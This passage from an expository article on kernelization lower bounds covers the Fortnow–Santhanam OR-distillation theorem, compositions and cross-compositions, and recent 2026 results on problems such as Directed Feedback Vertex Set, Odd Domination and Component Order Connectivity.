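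For general directed graphs, Lokshtanov and colleagues still described the question as open in September 2026, and the AI results of that autumn did not settle it. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proves that it is NP-hard to find a directed feedback vertex set within any constant factor of the smallest. This does not rule out a polynomial kernel. Deleting every vertex of a core with k³ vertices, for example, only guarantees a solution within a factor of k² of the smallest, which is not a constant. *OpenAI Math* lists no kernel for the problem among its result families. Fortnow reports that the model solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, so this absence is little evidence about whether a polynomial kernel exists.

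In *Toward a human-friendly proof of a polynomial bound* (November 2026), Campos, Ibiapina and colleagues worked with language models to prove that if a directed graph has at most k vertex-disjoint cycles, then deleting a number of vertices polynomial in k is enough to remove all its cycles. The polynomial has degree 20,031,569, and the previous bound was a tower of eight exponentials. The theorem limits how many vertices must be deleted, but a kernel also has to shrink the rest of the graph, which can be arbitrarily large even without cycles.

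Results for problems related to Directed Feedback Vertex Set are mixed. The undirected version has a quadratic kernel, and the planar directed version has a polynomial one. Sheng and Xiao also cite polynomial kernels for directed graphs in which no cycle without shortcuts is long. But in Directed Multiway Cut, the task is to delete k vertices so that no directed path joins two terminals, and this problem has no polynomial kernel even with two terminals, unless NP ⊆ coNP/poly. The two problems are closely related, since Chen and colleagues' algorithm for Directed Feedback Vertex Set works by solving a directed cut problem, but no one has transferred the impossibility proof from Directed Multiway Cut to Directed Feedback Vertex Set.

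## Why can many hard instances not be packed into one short one?

Like most proofs of its kind, the proof that Directed Multiway Cut has no polynomial kernel relies on a theorem about many instances at once. Suppose someone has a million formulas and wants to know whether at least one of them is satisfiable. Unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, no fast procedure can always pack such a collection into a single short question with the same answer. "Short" means that the question's length depends on the length of one formula and not on the number of formulas. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam proved this in *Infeasibility of Instance Compression and Succinct PCPs for NP* (2007), answering a question that had come up independently in cryptography and in parameterized complexity.

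### Two routes to the same question

Harnik and Naor raised the question in 2006, in their work on cryptography. They looked at NP problems whose instances are long but whose certificates are short, such as SAT for formulas with few variables and many clauses. If the instance has m bits and the certificate has n, a compression algorithm in their sense must run in polynomial time and produce a string that preserves the answer and has length polynomial in n and log m. For example, someone who cannot solve an instance today could store the short version until faster computers or better algorithms arrive. The short version may be harder to solve than the original, but in their main applications nobody has to solve it.

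An error-free compression algorithm for SAT would have turned any one-way function (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert) into a collision-resistant hash function, which shortens its input, yet no fast algorithm can find two inputs with the same output. It would have been enough to compress a large collection of small formulas while preserving whether at least one of them is satisfiable.

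Bodlaender and colleagues wanted to explain why nobody could find a polynomial kernel for k-Path and similar problems, and they needed a plausible hypothesis to base the explanation on. They defined a distillation algorithm as one that merges many instances of a problem into one short instance of the same problem, and conjectured that no NP-complete problem has one. Fortnow and Santhanam then sent them a proof that such an algorithm would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, and they included the proof in their technical report of November 2007.

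### The theorem

An OR-distillation of a problem L into a problem R is an algorithm that takes any number t of strings, each n bits long, and returns one string y such that

- y is a yes-instance of R exactly when at least one of the t strings is a yes-instance of L,
- the length of y is at most some fixed polynomial in n, however large t is, and
- the running time is polynomial in the total length of the input, t × n.

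The theorem is then: *if an NP-hard problem has an OR-distillation into any problem R, then coNP ⊆ NP/poly.*

Without the limit on length, the algorithm could copy out its input, and without the limit on time, it could solve all the instances.

In Lipton's (2013) *In Praise Of Chalk Talks*, Bob has a large number of hard problems of n bits each, and he can telephone an alien who can solve any problem, "decidable or not". But the line carries only n² bits, far fewer than Bob's problems take up together. Bob has to find out whether *any* of the problems has the answer yes, and sending one of them doesn't settle that if its answer is no. Lipton first wrote that Bob had to pick one problem and solve it, but a reader objected that Bob could then simply send that one, since n bits fit easily into n².

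We can expect Bob to fail because a message with fewer bits than there are instances has less than one bit for each. *Kernelization lower bounds*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes this as forgetting some of the instances and asks how a fast algorithm could have known they were safe to discard. If a discarded instance was the only one with the answer yes, the message gives the wrong answer.

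This is not yet a proof, because the message has to preserve only one bit in total. Fortnow and Santhanam instead proved that anyone who could pack instances this way could also write short, checkable proofs that the answer to particular instances is no.

### The proof

Let D be an OR-distillation of an NP-hard problem L into R, and fix an instance length n. The number of bits D outputs is bounded by a polynomial in n that does not depend on t, the number of input instances. We can therefore choose t larger than this bound but still polynomial in n. For example, if D never returns more than n³ bits, we can take t = n³ + 1. From here on, D takes exactly t instances at a time and returns fewer than t bits.

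Let N be the set of all n-bit no-instances of L, with size |N|. In *Lower Bounds for Kernelization*, Bläsius presents the main step as repeatedly halving N.

If order counts and instances may repeat, there are |N|ᵗ ways to fill a bundle with no-instances. Fewer than 2ᵗ strings have fewer than t bits, so some string z must be the output for at least |N|ᵗ / 2ᵗ = (|N|/2)ᵗ of these bundles.

Let C be the set of no-instances that appear in at least one of the bundles that D maps to z. Members of C can form at most |C|ᵗ different bundles, so |C|ᵗ is at least (|N|/2)ᵗ, and |C| is at least |N|/2. At least half of all no-instances therefore belong to some bundle of no-instances that D maps to z.

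Next, we set C aside and apply the same argument to bundles filled from the remaining no-instances. A second string accounts for at least half of those, a third for at least half of the rest, and so on. There are at most 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the no-instances run out after at most n + 1 rounds. The advice for length n is the resulting list of at most n + 1 strings, each shorter than t bits.

Every string on the list is a no-instance of R, because D produced it from a bundle that contained only no-instances of L.

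To prove that x is a no-instance, a prover gives the checker a bundle of t strings that includes x. The checker runs D on the bundle and accepts if the output is on the list.

- If x is a no-instance, some string on the list accounts for it, so a suitable bundle exists.
- If x is a yes-instance, every bundle that contains x has at least one yes-instance in it, so D maps the bundle to a yes-instance of R. The list contains only no-instances of R, so the checker rejects whatever companions the prover chooses.

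The bundle has t × n bits, which is polynomial in n, and D runs on it in polynomial time. The no-instances of L therefore have short certificates that a polynomial-time checker can confirm using advice.

It remains to get from L to all of coNP. Take unsatisfiability as the example. Since L is NP-hard, a polynomial-time reduction translates any formula into an instance of L, and that instance is a no-instance exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A certificate for the translated instance then serves as a certificate for the formula. The translated instances may have different lengths, so the advice includes one list for each length that can occur. The same works for every other problem in coNP, and so coNP ⊆ NP/poly. ∎

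If L is SAT, the certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable consists of t − 1 other formulas, with no explanation of why the original has no satisfying assignment. These other formulas must all be unsatisfiable too, because a single satisfiable one would lead to an output that is not on the list.

The checker only compares the output with the strings on the list, so it never has to decide whether a string is a yes-instance of R. The list is given as advice, which does not have to be computable. R can therefore be any problem, even an undecidable one, which is why Bläsius calls the theorem essentially information-theoretic. The freedom in choosing R is smaller than it looks, however, because the original input and its certificate together prove that the short string is a yes-instance, as Harnik and Naor observe about error-free compression. Every yes-instance that D can actually return therefore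 has a proof that is polynomial in the length of the original input, though perhaps not in the length of the short string.

The conclusion is coNP ⊆ NP/poly rather than P = NP because the proof does not yield a fast algorithm for L. No fast way to compute the list is known, and even given the list, the prover still has to find the right companions.

### An example with 1,000 no-instances

Suppose n is 10 and 1,000 of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits are no-instances. Let t be 20, so that D packs 20 strings, 200 bits in total, into at most 19 bits.

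There are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ bundles of no-instances and only 1,048,575 possible outputs, so some output must come from at least 9.53 × 10⁵³ bundles. Because 499 no-instances can form only about 9.16 × 10⁵³ bundles, at least 500 different no-instances appear in the bundles that lead to this output. That leaves at most 500 for the second round, and the following rounds leave at most 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. Ten strings are therefore enough to account for all 1,000 no-instances.

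A list of ten 19-bit strings takes up 190 bits, whereas a table with the answer for every string of length 10 takes up 1,024 bits. This saving is modest, but it grows quickly with the length of the instances. For instances of 1,000 bits, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the list would have at most 1,001 strings.

### A second proof, by way of a game

Drucker gives another proof, which replaces the repeated halving with a game. He calls the set of all outputs that D can produce from bundles containing x the *shadow* of x. If a no-instance of R lies in the shadow of x, then x is a no-instance of L. He seeks a short list of no-instances of R that includes at least one from the shadow of every no-instance of L.

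In the game, Maker picks a no-instance z of R and Breaker picks a no-instance x of L, neither seeing the other's choice. Breaker wins if z lies outside the shadow of x. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if Maker can do well against every probability distribution over x, then Maker has a single distribution over z that does equally well against every x. So it is enough to consider a Breaker who draws x from a distribution that Maker knows.

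Against such a Breaker, Maker draws t instances independently from the same distribution and runs D on them. Call a string z bad if it lies in the shadow of a randomly drawn x with probability at most 1 − 1/n. Whenever D returns z, z lies in the shadow of all t instances, so D returns any particular bad string with probability at most (1 − 1/n)ᵗ. Drucker takes t = n¹⁰ and outputs of n³ bits, which makes this probability less than 2^(−n⁹). Only 2^(n³) strings could be bad, so the output is almost certainly not bad, and a good z therefore exists.

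Maker thus has a random strategy that misses any given x with probability at most 1/n. If Maker draws n strings independently with this strategy, they all miss a given x with probability at most 1/nⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ possible x, so for n above 2 we can choose n strings such that every x is missed by fewer than n of them. These strings can serve as the advice. This gives much the same result as before, but Drucker considers the minimax theorem crucial to his stronger results, which also cover AND-distillation and algorithms that make errors.

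### How long the output may be

The halving argument assumed outputs of fewer than t bits, but similar reasoning works for longer ones. Suppose D may return about t log₂ t bits. There are then about 2^(t log₂ t) = tᵗ possible outputs, so some output comes from at least |N|ᵗ / tᵗ bundles. By the same reasoning as before, that output accounts for at least |N|/t of the no-instances.

Each string on the list now accounts for only a fraction 1/t of the remaining no-instances, instead of half. After s rounds, at most 2ⁿ × (1 − 1/t)ˢ remain, which falls below 1 once s exceeds about 0.7 × t × n. The list is longer than before but still polynomial in n, which is enough for the proof. A constant factor c in front of t log t changes the fraction to 1/tᶜ, and the list remains polynomial.

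| Largest output, in bits | Share of the remaining no-instances per string | Strings on the list |
|---|---|---|
| under t | 1/2 | n + 1 |
| t log t | 1/t | about 0.7 × t × n |
| c × t log t | 1/tᶜ | about 0.7 × tᶜ × n |
| t × √n | 1/2^√n | about 0.7 × 2^√n × n |

In the example with 1,000 no-instances and t = 20, if outputs could be up to 85 bits long, each chosen string would still cover at least a twentieth of the remaining no-instances, so 135 strings would be enough to cover all 1,000.

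The last row of the table shows where the method stops working. If D may keep √n bits per instance, the list could need more than 2^√n strings. For instances of 10,000 bits, that is more than 2¹⁰⁰ strings, far too many for advice. The precise theorem is therefore that, for any t polynomial in n, no polynomial-time algorithm can pack t instances of an NP-complete problem into O(t log t) bits, unless NP ⊆ coNP/poly.

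Copying the input produces t × n bits, far more than the output sizes the theorem rules out. Drucker called this gap a mystery in 2013 and asked what would follow if someone could pack t instances of SAT into t × √n bits. No theorem can exclude such packing for every NP-complete problem, because some have wasteful encodings. If each instance consists of √n meaningful bits followed by zeros, an algorithm can delete the zeros.

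The output length of an OR-distillation must not grow with t, but the proof also works if the length grows slightly more slowly than t. For example, an output of at most √t × n³ bits is shorter than t bits once t is larger than n⁶, so the halving argument applies. In general, a bound of t^(1−ε) times a polynomial in n is enough for any fixed ε above zero.

Chen, Flum and Müller, in *Lower Bounds for Kernelizations*, refined the method along these lines within months of the original proof. They showed that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can shrink every formula with k variables and length m to an equivalent formula of length at most m^(1−ε) times a polynomial in k. This matters for cryptography because Harnik and Naor had noted that shrinking m bits to m^(1−ε) would be enough for some of their applications.

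### What the theorem does not exclude

The proof relies on D being fast only when the checker runs D on the prover's bundle. The counting argument works for any map from bundles to short strings, however slow. The theorem therefore does not apply to preprocessing that takes exponential time.

It also matters which errors D makes. If D maps even one bundle containing a yes-instance x to a string on the list, the checker will accept that bundle as proof that x is a no-instance. Errors in the other direction are less harmful because they can only make it harder to find a proof for a true no-instance. Drucker notes that the technique extends to randomized algorithms that never turn a yes into a no. The technique left open the case of errors in both directions, as well as AND-distillation, where the same counting yields only certificates for yes-instances, which problems in NP already have.

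Fortnow and Santhanam concluded that Harnik and Naor's route to hash functions was not viable in its present form. In a later version of their paper, Harnik and Naor replied that a weaker kind of compression might still be enough, one that works only on formulas that come with a short certificate showing whether they are satisfiable. The theorem does not rule this out, because its surprising conclusion is that unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates of unsatisfiability, and the unsatisfiable formulas here already have them. Harnik and Naor's other applications, including a construction of one-way functions from problems that are hard on average, tolerate some errors in the compression.

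The theorem also does not prevent particular families of instances from shrinking a great deal. Harnik and Naor give the example of formulas that are either satisfiable or so far from satisfiable that every assignment violates a large share of the clauses. A random sample of the clauses can replace such a formula. Take a formula with 100 variables in which every assignment violates at least 10 percent of the clauses, and pick 1,000 clauses at random. A given assignment satisfies all of them with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Summing over all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, the probability that any of them satisfies the whole sample is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the sample. The size of the sample does not depend on how many clauses the original formula had.

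Another example is a problem with very few yes-instances. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string of m bits that looks random, and the problem is to decide whether a given m-bit string is one of its outputs. The algorithm picks a random hash function that maps m bits to 2n bits, and stores the function together with the hash of the string. Describing the function takes only O(n) + log m bits. Storing just the first 2n bits of the string would not work, because the string may differ from a true output in a single later bit. The new question is whether some seed leads to an output with the same hash. For a true output, the answer is always yes. For any other string, each of the 2ⁿ seeds produces a matching hash with probability about 1 in 2²ⁿ, so the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 2ⁿ. With seeds of 100 bits, the hash has 200 bits and the chance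 of error is negligible.

The same idea works for any problem with sufficiently few yes-instances. However, *Infeasibility of Instance Compression and Succinct PCPs for NP* credits Harry Buhrman with using the theorem to show that no NP-complete problem has only a subexponential number of yes-instances unless NP ⊆ coNP/poly.

The theorem alone does not rule out a polynomial kernel for any particular problem. It applies to every NP-hard problem, including Vertex Cover, which has a kernel with 2k vertices. These results are compatible because a kernel shrinks an instance only relative to its parameter. A vertex cover of t separate graphs must include a cover for each graph, so the parameter grows in proportion to t and the kernel grows with it. A polynomial kernel leads to an OR-distillation only if there is also a way to merge many instances into one whose parameter stays small. This is easy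 for k-Path, since a path of length k in a collection of separate graphs must lie entirely within one of them.

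## How is a given problem shown to have no small core?

To show that a problem has no polynomial kernel, researchers look for a way to merge many of its instances into one while keeping the parameter small. Bodlaender and colleagues called such a procedure a composition. A composition combined with a polynomial kernel would give an OR-distillation, which Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem rules out unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

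### From merging to packing

An OR-composition takes t instances of a parameterized problem, all with the same parameter k. In time polynomial in their total length, it returns a single instance with parameter k′ such that

- the new instance is a yes-instance exactly when at least one of the t instances is, and
- k′ is at most a fixed polynomial in k, however large t is.

In an AND-composition, the new instance has the answer yes exactly when all the old ones do, rather than when at least one does. The new instance may be as long as all the old ones together, because only its parameter has to stay small. Compositions therefore exist for many problems that have no distillation.

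Suppose an NP-hard problem has both an OR-composition and a polynomial kernel. Take t instances of at most n bits each and group them by parameter. An instance's length includes its parameter written in unary, so the parameter is at most n and there are at most n + 1 groups. The composition merges each group into one instance whose parameter is polynomial in n, and the kernelization algorithm shrinks each merged instance to a core of size polynomial in n. The total length of the cores is therefore polynomial in n and does not depend on t. At least one core is a yes-instance exactly when at least one of the t original instances is, so the procedure is an OR-distillation.

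The output is a list of instances rather than a single instance of the original problem, but the theorem allows any target problem. This also lets a compression replace the kernel in the argument, so a composition rules out polynomial compressions too.

### k-Path

For k-Path, the composition combines the t graphs into one disconnected graph and leaves k unchanged. This works because any path lies within one of the original graphs. *2b. Kernel Lower Bounds* (Gaspers, 2018) illustrates the conflict between this composition and a polynomial kernel, using a kernel of kᶜ bits and kᶜ + 1 graphs. If k is 20 and the kernel has k³ bits, 8,001 graphs would have to fit into 8,000 bits. Since k-Path is also NP-hard, it has no polynomial kernel unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

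The problem is nevertheless fixed-parameter tractable, by a method of Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick called color-coding. To find a path of k vertices, the algorithm gives each vertex in the graph one of k colors at random and looks for a path on which every color appears exactly once. For each vertex and each set of colors, it records whether some path ending at that vertex uses exactly those colors, once each. There are 2ᵏ sets of colors, so this takes time 2ᵏ times a polynomial. A given path of k vertices receives k different colors with probability k!/kᵏ, which is about 1 in 2,756 for k = 10 and always more than e⁻ᵏ. Repeating the coloring often enough therefore finds a path, if there is one, in time exponential only in k.

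Placing graphs side by side also works for finding a cycle of at least k vertices, and for deciding whether a fixed connected graph H is a minor of a larger graph. If H is disconnected, its pieces might appear in different graphs. Bodlaender and colleagues prevent this by adding a new vertex to H and to each of the t graphs, and joining it to every other vertex in its graph. This makes H connected.

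Independent Set, the problem of finding a given number of vertices with no edges among them, needs another adjustment. The parameter is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree and does not grow when separate graphs are combined without adding edges between them. But independent sets in separate graphs add up, so a large one in the combined graph does not show that any single graph has a large one. Bodlaender and colleagues therefore use a version in which each instance includes an independent set, and the task is to decide whether the graph has another with one more vertex. If 100 graphs each come with an independent set of seven vertices, the combined graph comes with a set of 700, and it has a set of 701 exactly when some graph has a set of eight. This version is still NP-hard, and a polynomial kernel for the ordinary problem would give a polynomial kernel for this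 version.

### SAT measured by its number of variables

Formulas are harder to combine. Writing several formulas one after another requires all of them to hold, which gives an AND rather than an OR. The composition Gaspers presents for SAT, parameterized by the number of variables n, instead adds a few new variables whose values select which formula must hold.

Suppose there are three formulas F₁, F₂ and F₃, each a list of clauses over the same n variables. (If the variables have different names, the algorithm renames them.) Add two selector variables, a and b, and extend the clauses as follows:

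| Formula | Setting that switches it on | Addition to each of its clauses |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | a false, b false | "or a or b" |
| F₂ | a false, b true | "or a or not b" |
| F₃ | a true, b false | "or not a or b" |

If a and b are both false, the addition to F₁'s clauses is false, so the original variables must satisfy those clauses. The additions to the other clauses are true, so those clauses hold whatever values the n original variables take. The other two settings in the table do the same for F₂ and F₃. Setting both a and b to true corresponds to no formula and would satisfy every clause, so the algorithm adds the clause (not a or not b) to forbid it. The merged formula is then satisfiable exactly when at least one of the three formulas is.

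For t formulas, log₂ t selectors, rounded up, are enough. A million formulas over 50 variables need 20 selectors, which gives 70 variables in total and leaves 48,576 unused selector settings to forbid.

In a composition, the parameter may not grow with t, even logarithmically. If t is at most 2ⁿ, there are at most n selectors, so the merged formula has at most 2n variables, whatever the value of t. If t is larger than 2ⁿ, the algorithm instead tries all 2ⁿ assignments on every formula. This takes fewer than t² checks, so the running time is polynomial in the input length. The algorithm then returns a satisfiable formula if it found one, and F₁ otherwise.

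SAT therefore has no polynomial kernel or compression in the number of variables, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

The composition depends on clauses being allowed to grow. *Guarantees and Limits of Preprocessing in Constraint Satisfaction and Reasoning* (2014) notes that if every clause has three literals (variables or their negations), deleting duplicate clauses already gives a polynomial kernel, since only O(n³) different clauses exist over n variables. With 50 variables there are 156,800. Dell and van Melkebeek proved that, under the standard assumption, no compression can lower the exponent below 3, a result that *Kernelization Bounds for Constrained Coloring* (2026) restates. The composition fails for such formulas because the selectors lengthen every clause. The usual way to cut long clauses back to three literals introduces new variables for each clause, so the number of variables grows with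 the number of formulas.

Molter and Zehavi use selector variables for a harder problem, which asks whether some setting of one group of a formula's variables works for every setting of another group. Under a suitable assumption, this problem has no kernel of size polynomial in the number of variables, even if the preprocessing can call a SAT solver.

### Cross-composition

The case distinction for t > 2ⁿ has little to do with SAT, and other early proofs needed similar workarounds. *Kernelization Lower Bounds By Cross-Composition* (Bodlaender, Jansen and Kratsch, 2012) introduced a more flexible definition that makes most of these workarounds unnecessary. A cross-composition merges t instances of some NP-hard problem L into one instance of the parameterized problem Q under study. The merged instance must again be a yes-instance exactly when at least one of the inputs is, and its parameter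 must be bounded by a polynomial in s + log t, where s is the length of the longest input.

The algorithm only has to merge instances that are similar. Its designer can choose any definition of similarity that a fast algorithm can test and that divides instances of length at most s into only polynomially many classes. For graph problems, the designer can usually assume that all t graphs have the same number of vertices and the same target solution size. Without this rule, the designer would first have to pad the smaller graphs until they matched.

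L can be any NP-hard problem, including a restricted version of Q itself, so the designer can pick one whose instances are easy to combine. Because the inputs have no parameter, the parameter of the merged instance can depend on the length of an input, whereas a composition must bound it in terms of k alone.

The allowance for log t makes room for selectors. The proof still works with this allowance because the algorithm can discard duplicate instances without changing the OR. Fewer than 2ˢ⁺¹ different strings have at most s bits, so log₂ t is then less than s + 1. The rest of the proof is as before. The algorithm sorts the instances into classes, merges each class, compresses the results and writes them in a list.

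Bodlaender, Jansen and Kratsch apply this to Clique, the problem of finding ℓ vertices that are all neighbors of each other, with the size of a given vertex cover as the parameter. The vertices outside the cover have no edges among themselves, so a clique contains at most one of them. Trying every subset of the cover, with or without one outside vertex, solves the problem in about 2ᵏ times n² steps. They show that it still has no polynomial kernel by merging t graphs, each with vertices numbered from 1 to n, into one graph with three kinds of vertices:

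- A grid has ℓ rows and n columns, with an edge between any two vertices that differ in both row and column. If a clique contains ℓ grid vertices, they lie in ℓ different columns, which represent ℓ different vertex numbers.
- Each of the t input graphs has one vertex to represent it. These t vertices have edges to the whole grid but not to each other.
- Each pair of numbers p and q has three markers, for "p is not chosen", "q is not chosen" and "p and q are neighbors". Markers of the same pair have no edges to each other, while markers of different pairs always do. The "not chosen" markers have edges to all t representatives and to the whole grid except the column in question. The "neighbors" marker has edges to the whole grid, but only to the representatives of graphs in which p and q are neighbors.

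The question in the merged instance is whether there is a clique with ℓ + 1 + n(n − 1)/2 vertices. A clique that large must contain ℓ grid vertices, one representative, and one marker for every pair. If the grid vertices represent both p and q, only the "neighbors" marker for that pair can be in the clique, so p and q must be neighbors in the represented graph. The ℓ chosen numbers therefore form a clique in that graph. Conversely, a clique of ℓ vertices in any input graph gives a clique of the required size.

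The grid and the markers form a vertex cover of size ℓn + 3n(n − 1)/2, because the t representatives have no edges among themselves. For graphs with 20 vertices and ℓ = 5, the cover has 670 vertices, however many graphs there are.

In many constructions, the main difficulty is preventing a solution that mixes parts of different instances. Pilipczuk (2014), in *Lower bounds for polynomial kernelization*, shows how to do this for Set Cover, where the task is to choose k sets that together contain every element of a universe. The parameter is the size of the universe. In his version, the sets come in k families and the solution takes one set from each family. Merging t instances pools their first families, their second families and so on, so a solution could take one set from instance 3 and another from instance 5.

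To ensure that the chosen sets all come from the same instance, Pilipczuk numbers the instances in binary. For each pair of families, he adds two new elements per binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1. Each set in one family receives the elements that match its instance's number, and each set in the other receives the elements for the opposite digits. The sets chosen from the two families cover all these elements only if their instance numbers are the same. With 1,024 instances and five families, this adds 200 elements to the universe.

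### Carrying a lower bound to another problem

Once a few problems are known to have no polynomial kernel, reductions that control the parameter can extend the result to others. A polynomial parameter transformation from P to Q is a polynomial-time reduction in which the new parameter is at most a polynomial in the old one. If Q had a polynomial compression, transforming an instance of P into one of Q and then compressing it would give a polynomial compression for P. So if P has no polynomial compression, neither does Q.

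The reductions that prove NP-hardness often lack this property. The textbook reduction from SAT to Vertex Cover produces a graph whose smallest vertex cover grows with the number of clauses, so it doesn't carry the lower bound for SAT over to Vertex Cover, which has a kernel with 2k vertices.

Some transformations are almost trivial. SAT is easy when every clause has at most two literals. A backdoor is a set of variables such that any assignment to them leaves a formula of this kind. Given a backdoor of size k, an algorithm can solve the formula by trying all 2ᵏ assignments to the backdoor. To show that there is no polynomial kernel in k, Gaspers takes any formula and uses all its variables as the backdoor. *Guarantees and Limits of Preprocessing in Constraint Satisfaction and Reasoning* proves that there is no polynomial kernel even if all clauses have three literals. This is consistent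 with the O(n³) bound, because the formula can have many variables outside the backdoor.

Another approach is to invent a problem with an easy composition and transform it into the problem of interest. Steiner Tree asks whether a given set of terminals can be connected by adding at most k other vertices of the graph, and the parameter is k plus the number of terminals. Pilipczuk starts from Colorful Graph Motif, which asks whether a graph whose vertices have k colors contains a connected piece with exactly one vertex of each color. Placing graphs side by side is a composition for this problem, provided they all use the same k colors. The transformation adds one terminal per color and connects it to all vertices of that color. Each terminal needs a neighbor of its own color, so a solution with k added vertices must contain exactly one vertex of each color. Each terminal is then adjacent to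 only one chosen vertex, so the chosen vertices must be connected among themselves.

The table lists some problems on both sides of the line, where "no" means "not unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly".

| Problem | Parameter | Polynomial kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | solution size | yes, 2k vertices |
| d-Hitting Set, for fixed d | solution size | yes, O(kᵈ) sets |
| Feedback Vertex Set | solution size | yes, O(k²) vertices |
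| Feedback Vertex Set | deletions needed to leave a clique | no |
| Odd Cycle Transversal | solution size | yes, randomized |
| Odd Cycle Transversal | deletions needed to leave a clique | no |
| SAT, three literals per clause | number of variables | yes, O(n³) clauses |
| SAT | number of variables | no |
| k-Path | length of the path | no |
| Independent Set | treewidth | no |
| Clique | size of a vertex cover | no |
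| Graph coloring | size of a vertex cover | no |
| Set Cover | number of elements | no |
| Set Cover | number of sets | no |
| Steiner Tree | terminals plus added vertices | no |
| Directed Multiway Cut, two terminals | solution size | no |
| Directed Feedback Vertex Set | solution size | unknown; yes for planar graphs |

### Odd Domination

Two papers from 2026 combine these tools. *Parameterized Complexity of Odd Domination and its Generalization* (Kokai, Saito and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem related to the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button switches its own lamp and the neighboring ones. In Odd Domination, every vertex of a graph is a lamp that is on, and the question is whether at most k presses can turn them all off. Each vertex therefore needs an odd number of presses among itself and its neighbors. Strong evidence suggests that the problem is not fixed-parameter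 tractable with k as the parameter, so the paper also considers parameters that describe the structure of the graph.

The proof starts from an auxiliary problem with red and blue vertices, in which the red ones come in k groups. A solution picks one red vertex from each group so that every blue vertex has an odd number of picked neighbors. To merge two instances, the proof pools their groups, as in Set Cover, and lets them share the same blue vertices. It then adds two blue vertices for each group except the last. One is adjacent to the first instance's part of that group and the second instance's part of the last group. The other is adjacent to the same parts with the instances swapped. If the picks in that group and the last group come from the same instance, each new vertex has one picked neighbor. If they come from different instances, one new vertex has two picked neighbors and the other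 has none, so the picks are not a solution because both numbers are even.

Merging instances in pairs combines t of them into one in about log₂ t rounds, and each round adds 2(k − 1) blue vertices. For 1,024 instances with k = 10, this adds 180 blue vertices in total. The number of red vertices grows with t, but the parameter is k plus the number of blue vertices, so the auxiliary problem has no polynomial kernel.

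A transformation then extends this result to Parity Domination, a generalization in which lamps may start on or off and a button need not affect its own lamp. The transformation adds one vertex per group, joined to every vertex in that group, which forces a solution to pick exactly one vertex from the group. The blue vertices and the k new ones form a vertex cover, so Parity Domination has no polynomial kernel when parameterized by the size of a vertex cover.

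In Odd Domination, the red vertices are lamps that must also go out. Kokai and colleagues ensure this by adding edges among the red vertices, or between them and copies of them, but these edges force every vertex cover to be large. Their constructions still rule out polynomial kernels for several smaller parameters, including the number of deletions needed to remove all cycles. Whether Odd Domination has a polynomial kernel in the size of a vertex cover remains open.

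### Component Order Connectivity

In *A Dividing Line for Structural Kernelization of Component Order Connectivity via Distance to Bounded Pathwidth*, Greilhuber and Sharma (2026) consider the problem of deleting k vertices so that every remaining connected piece has at most d vertices. With d = 1, this is Vertex Cover. They give a polynomial kernel when the parameter is d plus the number of deletions needed to leave only caterpillars, which are paths with single vertices attached. They also prove that without d there is no polynomial kernel, even if the parameter is k plus the size of a vertex cover.

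The negative result uses a chain of transformations that begins with Exact Set Cover, where the task is to choose sets that contain each of n elements exactly once. All sets have the same size r, so a solution has k = n/r sets. Dell and Marx had shown that, for each fixed r ≥ 3 and any constant ε > 0, no compression has size O(kʳ⁻ᵋ). A compression of size polynomial in n for all r would have one fixed exponent, so it would contradict this bound for every r larger than that exponent.

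The transformation builds a grid of vertices with a row for each element and a column for each set in the solution. Every column is a clique. For now, an extra rule allows at most one vertex in each row to survive, and the problem permits just enough deletions to leave exactly one in each row. The surviving vertex's column indicates which of the chosen sets contains that element.

The survivors in each column must also form one of the m available sets. Each column gets one further vertex for each available set, with edges to the column's vertices for all elements outside that set. The size limit d is m + r − 1. If more than r vertices survive in a column, no available set contains all their elements, so all m set vertices are attached to them and the piece is too large. Since n vertices survive in n/r columns, every column must have exactly r survivors. These r survivors and all m set vertices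 would together exceed the limit by one, so at least one set vertex must be detached, which happens only if its set consists of exactly the surviving elements.

The last step is to replace the extra rule with ordinary parts of the graph. For every two vertices u and v in the same row, at least one of which must be deleted, Greilhuber and Sharma add two vertices connected to each other, one also connected to u and the other to v, and raise k by one. Each new vertex also gets d − 1 neighbors that are connected to nothing else. One of the two new vertices has to be deleted, and the other then forms a piece of exactly d vertices with those attached to it. Its neighbor in the grid would make that piece too large, so it must be deleted as well.

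The grid and these added pairs form a vertex cover of size polynomial in n, even if the number m of sets is exponential in n. The problem is still fixed-parameter tractable in the size of a vertex cover. An algorithm can guess, for each vertex in the cover, whether to delete it or which piece it ends up in, and must then delete every vertex outside the cover that would connect two different pieces. The lower bound depends on d being about as large as m. If d counts towards the parameter, the construction's parameter is no longer small, and Greilhuber and Sharma's polynomial kernel applies.

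## When a small core exists, how small can it be?

A composition rules out every polynomial kernel. For problems that have a polynomial kernel, a more efficient way of merging instances can show that the exponent in the kernel's size bound is the best possible. Dell and van Melkebeek did this for d-SAT, which is SAT with d literals per clause, in *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses* (2010).

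As in the case of three literals, the number of different clauses over n variables is O(nᵈ), so a table with one bit for each possible clause records the whole formula. Dell and van Melkebeek's bound for three literals is one case of a general theorem: *for every d ≥ 3 and every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can compress every d-SAT formula with n variables to O(n^(d−ε)) bits, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.*

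The theorem restricts only the exponent. It would allow a compression that cuts the table to a thousandth of its size for every n, but not one to n^2.99 bits for d = 3. The theorem also depends on the time limit. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had shown that an algorithm taking about 2^(εn) steps can replace a d-SAT formula with about 2^(εn) formulas, each with a number of clauses linear in n.

### Talking to an all-powerful partner

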